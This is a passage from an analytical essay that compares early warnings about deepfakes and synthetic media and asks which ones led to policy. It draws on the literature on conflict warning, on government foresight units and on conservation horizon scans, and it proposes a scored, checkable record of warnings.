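The table includes the Senate committee and the Law Commission, which were not running foresight exercises, because they show what happens when advisers work closely with the people who make the law. In the last column, "strong" means the evidence is close to conclusive and "weak" means it is only suggestive.

| Warning | How specific | Commissioned by | That body's power | Cost of acting | Triggering event | What followed | Evidence that the warning caused it |
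|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary Committee, 1996 | High | Nobody; its own inquiry | Could draft laws | Little money, high legal risk | None known | 1996 Act; the Supreme Court struck down two parts | Strong: the same people warned and legislated |
| Allen and Chan, 2017 | Moderate | Director of IARPA | Research money | Low | Reddit videos | Congress gave IARPA a prize contest, apparently never held | Weak |
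| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | High on phishing | No client | None, but three authors worked at OpenAI | Low: a nine-month delay | GPT-2 itself | Staged release | Strong |
| Chesney and Citron, 2018 | High on timing and victims | No client | None | Low for narrow laws, high for platform immunity | Slowed-down Pelosi video | A hearing and two state election laws; immunity unchanged | Strong for the hearing's vocabulary, weak for the laws |
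| Bateman, 2020 | High | Carnegie Endowment | None | Low | Arup fraud | US Treasury unit asked banks to flag deepfakes | None known |
| European Parliament's study, 2021 | Moderate | Parliament's science panel | A share in making EU law | Moderate | None clear | Disclosure duty, which the Commission had already proposed | None for the proposal, unknown for the negotiations |
| Ukraine's government, March 2022 | Very high | Itself | Full control of its reply | Very low: one video | The forged surrender | A genuine video almost at once | Moderate: Zelensky might have replied anyway |
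| Law Commission, 2022 | High | British government | Could propose laws | Low | Existing abuse | Online Safety Act 2023 | Strong: close match to the recommendation |

### Testing the explanations

Bateman's study did well on the five questions, but no public decision can be traced to it. The Treasury unit's request to banks came four years later, ten months after the Arup fraud. In other cases, the quality of a warning seems to have influenced what was decided more than whether a decision was made. The English offence of sharing altered images closely follows the Law Commission's recommendation, and OpenAI's stated fears about GPT-2 match uses that the 2018 report had described.

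It mattered more whether the people warned could carry out the remedy themselves. Senators could draft a bill, OpenAI's staff could hold back a model, British ministers could put a clause before Parliament, and Zelensky could record a video. Allen and Chan also had a client with money, but they addressed their one recommendation on forgery to two other agencies, which had not asked for the report. The European study had readers inside a legislature, but it arrived three months after the Commission had proposed the disclosure duty. So having a client helps only if the warning asks for something the client can do, while the client is still deciding. Chessen asked Congress, three departments, the intelligence agencies and the technology companies to act, and none of them is known to have acted because of his report.

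Low cost helps explain why governments began with studies and prizes, but not which of them they carried through. IARPA apparently never held its detection contest, while Facebook held one at its own expense. Bateman's advice to banks was also cheap to follow.

Legal limits on regulating speech affected which laws lasted more than which laws passed. Texas legislators passed their ban despite constitutional doubts. Congress in 1996, California in 2024 and Hawaii all passed broad rules that courts later struck down. China's government faced no courts that could strike down its rules, and its first labelling rules were in force by 2020.

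Scandals and organised victims are easier to see in a sample of laws than in a sample of warnings. Of the nine laws on sexual deepfakes compared earlier, six followed a scandal or pressure from victims. One followed expert advice, Minnesota's 2023 law built on existing statutes, and Virginia's has no documented cause. There is less evidence of influence from organised industries. Platforms kept their legal immunity after the 2019 hearing, but the objection on record came from a politician, Devin Nunes.

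Officials acted fastest after a scandal when they had already begun relevant work. The FCC's quick ruling on cloned voices built on an inquiry it had already opened. Parliament had passed the English offence of making sexual deepfakes months before the Grok images pushed ministers to bring it into force. The European ban on nudification tools went into an amendment already under negotiation. Warnings that came with usable rules could have given officials a similar head start, but many of the reports from 2017 and 2018 offered only broad aims.

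### The dilemma of control

In 1980, David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described why early action is difficult. In a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he argued that governments can still control a technology while it is young, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the harm is plain, control has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes part of the expense to people having adjusted their lives to the technology and to obstruction by groups with an interest in keeping it.

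This "Collingridge dilemma" fits election deepfakes and cloned-voice fraud fairly well, since nobody in 2018 could have known how common either would become. It does not fit sexual deepfakes, because ignorance can't explain the delay in regulating them. Samantha Cole reported on them within weeks of their appearance, but most of the laws came years later. No powerful industry defended the early tools either. They were hard to control because anyone could copy them, so DeepNude kept circulating after its developers withdrew it.

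Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that people can correct later. According to Genus and Stirling, he recommended keeping several technical options open, making systems less sensitive to error, and avoiding dependence on a few very large units. OpenAI's decision to serve GPT-3 from its own computers was correctable, whereas publishing a model for download is not.

He also thought that experience with similar decisions could help people avoid big mistakes before they understood the technology. Britain's 1994 ban on "pseudo-photographs" of child abuse is an example, because Parliament described the image without specifying the tool used to make it.

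### Between warning and response

George and Holl (1997), in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, wrote that all specialists thought early warning essential to preventing conflict. Later researchers asked why governments so often fail to act on it. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2020), in *Warning about war*, compared warnings about Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine across three governments and three international organisations. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) reports that Meyer, De Franco and Otto's study challenges the usual view that leaders are to blame for refusing to listen.

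*(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019), a chapter on Rwanda, concludes that most of the sources later cited as warnings of the genocide contained no actual warning. A persuasive warning has to include claims about what is likely to happen, why it matters to the reader, and what to do. The American intelligence chief's 2019 sentence on deepfakes included the first two but not the third. The UCL ranking of AI crimes described the danger in detail but included little about remedies. By this standard, not every early mention of synthetic media was a warning.

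Officials hear many warnings at once, usually attached to a request for money, so they look for what each warner stands to gain. Effective warners therefore tend to be people the official trusts, with a record of sound judgement and a similar broad outlook, according to Meyer's *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (2020). He advises warners to state the likelihood, timing and scale of the danger and to offer steps the official can take today. However, proposing a step that seems politically impossible can damage the warner's credibility.

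Meyer also points out that officials reason from the last crisis they remember. European governments planned for COVID-19 as if it were influenza. For Adam Schiff, the last crisis was the Russian hacking of 2016, and Congress's first provisions on deepfakes likewise concerned foreign governments. Congress did not create a federal offence covering sexual deepfakes until 2025. One of the most successful conflict warnings that Meyer found explained how the violence would affect politicians' own voters. Warnings about election deepfakes did not need to make that connection, because the deepfakes threatened the politicians themselves.

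Some of this advice is hard to apply to synthetic media. A conflict warning concerns one region and goes to a few officials. Schools, police, banks and platforms can each address only part of the synthetic media problem, so someone has to divide it up before there is a particular official to persuade.

Researchers who study only ignored warnings will tend to recommend more warnings, and Meyer (2016), in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats*, argues that this could lead first to over-reaction and then to paralysis. He cites the 2009 swine flu outbreak, when the World Health Organization judged the spread correctly but was slow to recognise and announce that the virus was no more lethal than ordinary flu. From six pilot cases, he hypothesises three causes of both kinds of error: wrong lessons from earlier events, institutions that each watch one kind of threat, and officials who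 already want a particular outcome. The second cause fits the 2019 hearing, where Citron described sexual abuse to an intelligence committee.

Proctor (2024), in a monograph on intelligence warning, distinguishes exploratory warning, which informs strategy and budgets, from transition warning, which tracks a specific threat closely so that officials know when to carry out a plan. Nearly all the foresight reports on synthetic media were exploratory. Ukraine's was a transition warning, and the only warning in the table to name a particular forgery shortly before it appeared. American banks had nobody tracking AI fraud in this way, which helps explain why figures on it came so late.

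### Foresight units inside governments

The UK Government Office for Science commissioned the School of International Futures' *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021) to find out how other countries connect foresight with policy. The researchers studied Canada, Finland, Malaysia, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United States through documents and interviews, and held a workshop with more than 30 practitioners. They found that no country had every feature of effective foresight, and they recommend bringing policy-makers into the exercises, placing a central unit near the heart of government, training staff and finding champions who stay in post.

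Researchers found that the policy-makers they interviewed valued foresight, but that it was much harder to show a direct link between a piece of foresight work and a particular policy. They also noted that many exercises had named pandemics as a key issue before COVID-19, but governments had failed to act on this or to keep paying attention. The OECD (2023) calls the distance between foresight expertise and its use the "foresight impact gap".

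The study is more useful as a description than as a test, because the researchers chose the eight countries partly for the influence they already believed foresight had there, and so could not compare successful systems with failed ones. The School also sells foresight services. The study's point about the importance of ownership still applies. In Singapore, a foresight unit under the finance ministry works long-term issues into other ministries' budgets, so a warning can lead to funding. Being close to decision-makers achieves less on its own. The US Government Accountability Office set up a Center for Strategic Foresight in 2018, but its 2020 briefing on deepfakes came five years before the federal offence covering sexual deepfakes.

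### What the conservation scans show

Conservation scientists have the longest published record of checking their own foresight. Bill Sutherland, a Cambridge zoologist, helped start their annual scans after American and European biofuel policies caught conservationists unprepared. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues) describes the latest scan, in which 26 participants consulted about 700 people and collected 96 issues. Each participant privately scored every issue from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and likely impact. They discussed 35 at a workshop, scored them again and published the 15 with the highest median ranks. *Conservation issues on the horizon* (Sutherland and Ockendon, 2019) puts the budget at £9,000 a year.

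*Ten Years On* traced what became of the first scan's 15 topics and found that 12 conservation organisations had become more aware of, and more involved in, most of them. In an earlier trial, reported in *Enhancing the value of horizon scanning through collaborative review*, Sutherland, Allison and colleagues asked 12 organisations to assess the same list when it was new. Each rated every issue's impact on its work and chose one of six levels of urgency, from ignoring the issue to acting now.

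Only 23 per cent of the representatives had heard of microplastic pollution, which became one of the scan's clearest successes. A quarter of the organisations saw a need for research, policy or practical work on it, and the median response was to track developments without acting. By contrast, 92 per cent saw a need for such work on biochar (charcoal buried to store carbon) and on moving species to new ranges, both of which at least 85 per cent already knew about. The familiar issues may have deserved more attention, but a scan is meant to draw attention to unfamiliar ones, and its accurate warning about microplastics had little immediate effect. *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* likewise found that some questions considered highly relevant had attracted few research reviews in ten years.

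Specific warnings could also fail to change decisions. Sutherland and Ockendon say the most successful issues are often specific ones, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic. Yet none of the 12 organisations planned to work on lionfish, and they rated the issue's impact among the lowest on the list. Most were British bodies with little to do in the Caribbean. Bateman's study was similarly precise, but it did not reach anyone obliged to respond.

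Expected action rose by 25 to 50 per cent for eight of the 15 issues after the organisations saw one another's ratings. Without a control group, it is hard to separate better judgement from a wish to keep up with the others. Banks or police forces could copy the procedure cheaply.

The scans' emphasis on novelty would be a mistake for synthetic media. In the 2026 exercise, participants normally dropped an issue if more than 55 per cent of them had heard of it. A similar rule in 2019 would probably have excluded sexual deepfakes, the best-documented harm of the time, in favour of less familiar issues. Fraudsters and propagandists also change their methods in response to warnings, whereas invasive species such as lionfish do not.

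### Objections to the comparison

A warning that helps prevent harm can look like a false alarm. The conservation scan for 2016 flagged unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, and an agreement that took effect in 2021 bans it for at least 16 years. Someone who counted only harms that happened would mark the scan wrong. But Sutherland and colleagues themselves say it is impossible to determine whether naming an issue in a scan affects how that issue develops.

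Comparing places can partly show whether a quiet election means that a law worked or that the threat was overstated. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a damaging election deepfake at 60 per cent in a state without a law and 20 per cent in a state with one, while a sceptic says 5 per cent in both. If one state passes a law and has a quiet election, the result does little to separate the two views, because the forecaster gave it an 80 per cent chance and the sceptic 95 per cent. But if ten states without a law also have quiet elections, the chance of that is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000, on the forecaster's view and 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, on the sceptic's. The real contrast is weaker because states are not independent, since the same tools and propagandists reach all of them. Even so, the rarity of campaign deepfakes in the 48 American states without laws in 2020 is evidence for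 the sceptic's view.

The sample is also small, and hindsight influenced its selection. Six explanations, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and eight cases cover at most eight. Bateman's study is enough to show that a precise warning with a cheap remedy does not always lead to action, but no number of cases like OpenAI's would prove that an owner always makes the difference. The selection probably also understates the influence of foresight, because a bank or police force that acts on private advice has no reason to say so publicly.

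Press coverage may have moved legislators more than any report did. Virginia's 2019 law is consistent with either influence, and the two are hard to separate because Allen wrote for Wired and journalists quoted Citron. Dates don't help much in telling them apart, but distinctive wording sometimes does. Schiff's use of "liar's dividend" at the 2019 hearing shows where he found the term, but not where his concern came from.

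The most serious objection to warnings is that they can do harm themselves. Ternovski and colleagues found that general warnings made people doubt genuine videos. Clients may also challenge forecasters too little. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) found that when an event was unlikely, people deciding how much to pay for a warning did not fully account for the rising cost of false alarms. The results are consistent with people tending to treat false alarms and missed events as the same kind of mistake.

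The risk that warnings make people doubt genuine footage is mainly an argument against telling the whole public to distrust what it sees. An accounts clerk can follow an instruction to ring the director back on a known number, and a family can use a secret word, without doubting any news video. Ukraine's government did address the public, but it described one expected forgery and soon released a genuine recording.

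### A record that others could check

Most of these disputes persist because nobody wrote down at the time who was supposed to do what. The conservation trial came close to fixing this by having each organisation name the events that would make it take an issue more seriously. Butterfly Conservation named a substantial fall in the production costs of laboratory-grown meat, and the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds named a government or company starting to spray particles into the stratosphere.

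A foresight body could add a named decision-maker, a date and a probability to its warnings. The invented example below shows what Bateman's 2020 study might have recorded.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Director of the US Treasury's financial crimes unit |
| Request | A code for suspected deepfakes in the reports that banks file |
| Existing plan | What the director intended to do before reading the study |
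| Trigger | A confirmed loss above 1 million dollars to a synthetic face on a video call |
| Date | 31 December 2024 |
| Probability | 35 per cent that the trigger occurs by then |
| Reply | Act now, wait for the trigger or decline, with a reason, within 90 days |

The Arup fraud would have met the trigger in January 2024, giving a Brier score of (0.35 − 1)², or about 0.42. The director's reply and existing plan would be better evidence of the study's influence than the score. If the director had written "wait for the trigger" and introduced the code that November, there would be strong evidence that the study had an effect, but it would deserve little credit if the director had already planned the code in 2020. Nobody outside the unit can tell whether the study influenced the decision.

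Published scores would also help a body that has to warn repeatedly, because readers could judge it by its whole record instead of its latest alarm. *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, a mathematical model prompted by the World Health Organization's search for better ways to alert its members, describes an agency that must weigh getting a strong response today against being believed next time.

Officials might refuse to take part, since the record would expose them if they ignored good advice. King's College London reports that Meyer sees this accountability as a benefit of clearer warnings. A foresight body could publish the request anyway and leave the reply blank. If publishing a trigger would help criminals, the body could publish only a hash of the entry, then reveal the text after the date so that anyone could check that it had not changed. Even a written agreement may achieve little.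 Sutherland and colleagues cautioned after their trial that busy managers might not fund the issues their staff had ranked highly, and two large global organisations had found the exercise impractical for their range of interests.

Scoring would also reward forecasters for choosing harms that somebody already counts. In 2020 it would have favoured bank fraud over fake nudes of schoolgirls, because banks measured their losses and nobody was surveying children. When nobody is measuring a harm, forecasters should first ask an agency that can pay for a survey to fund one.
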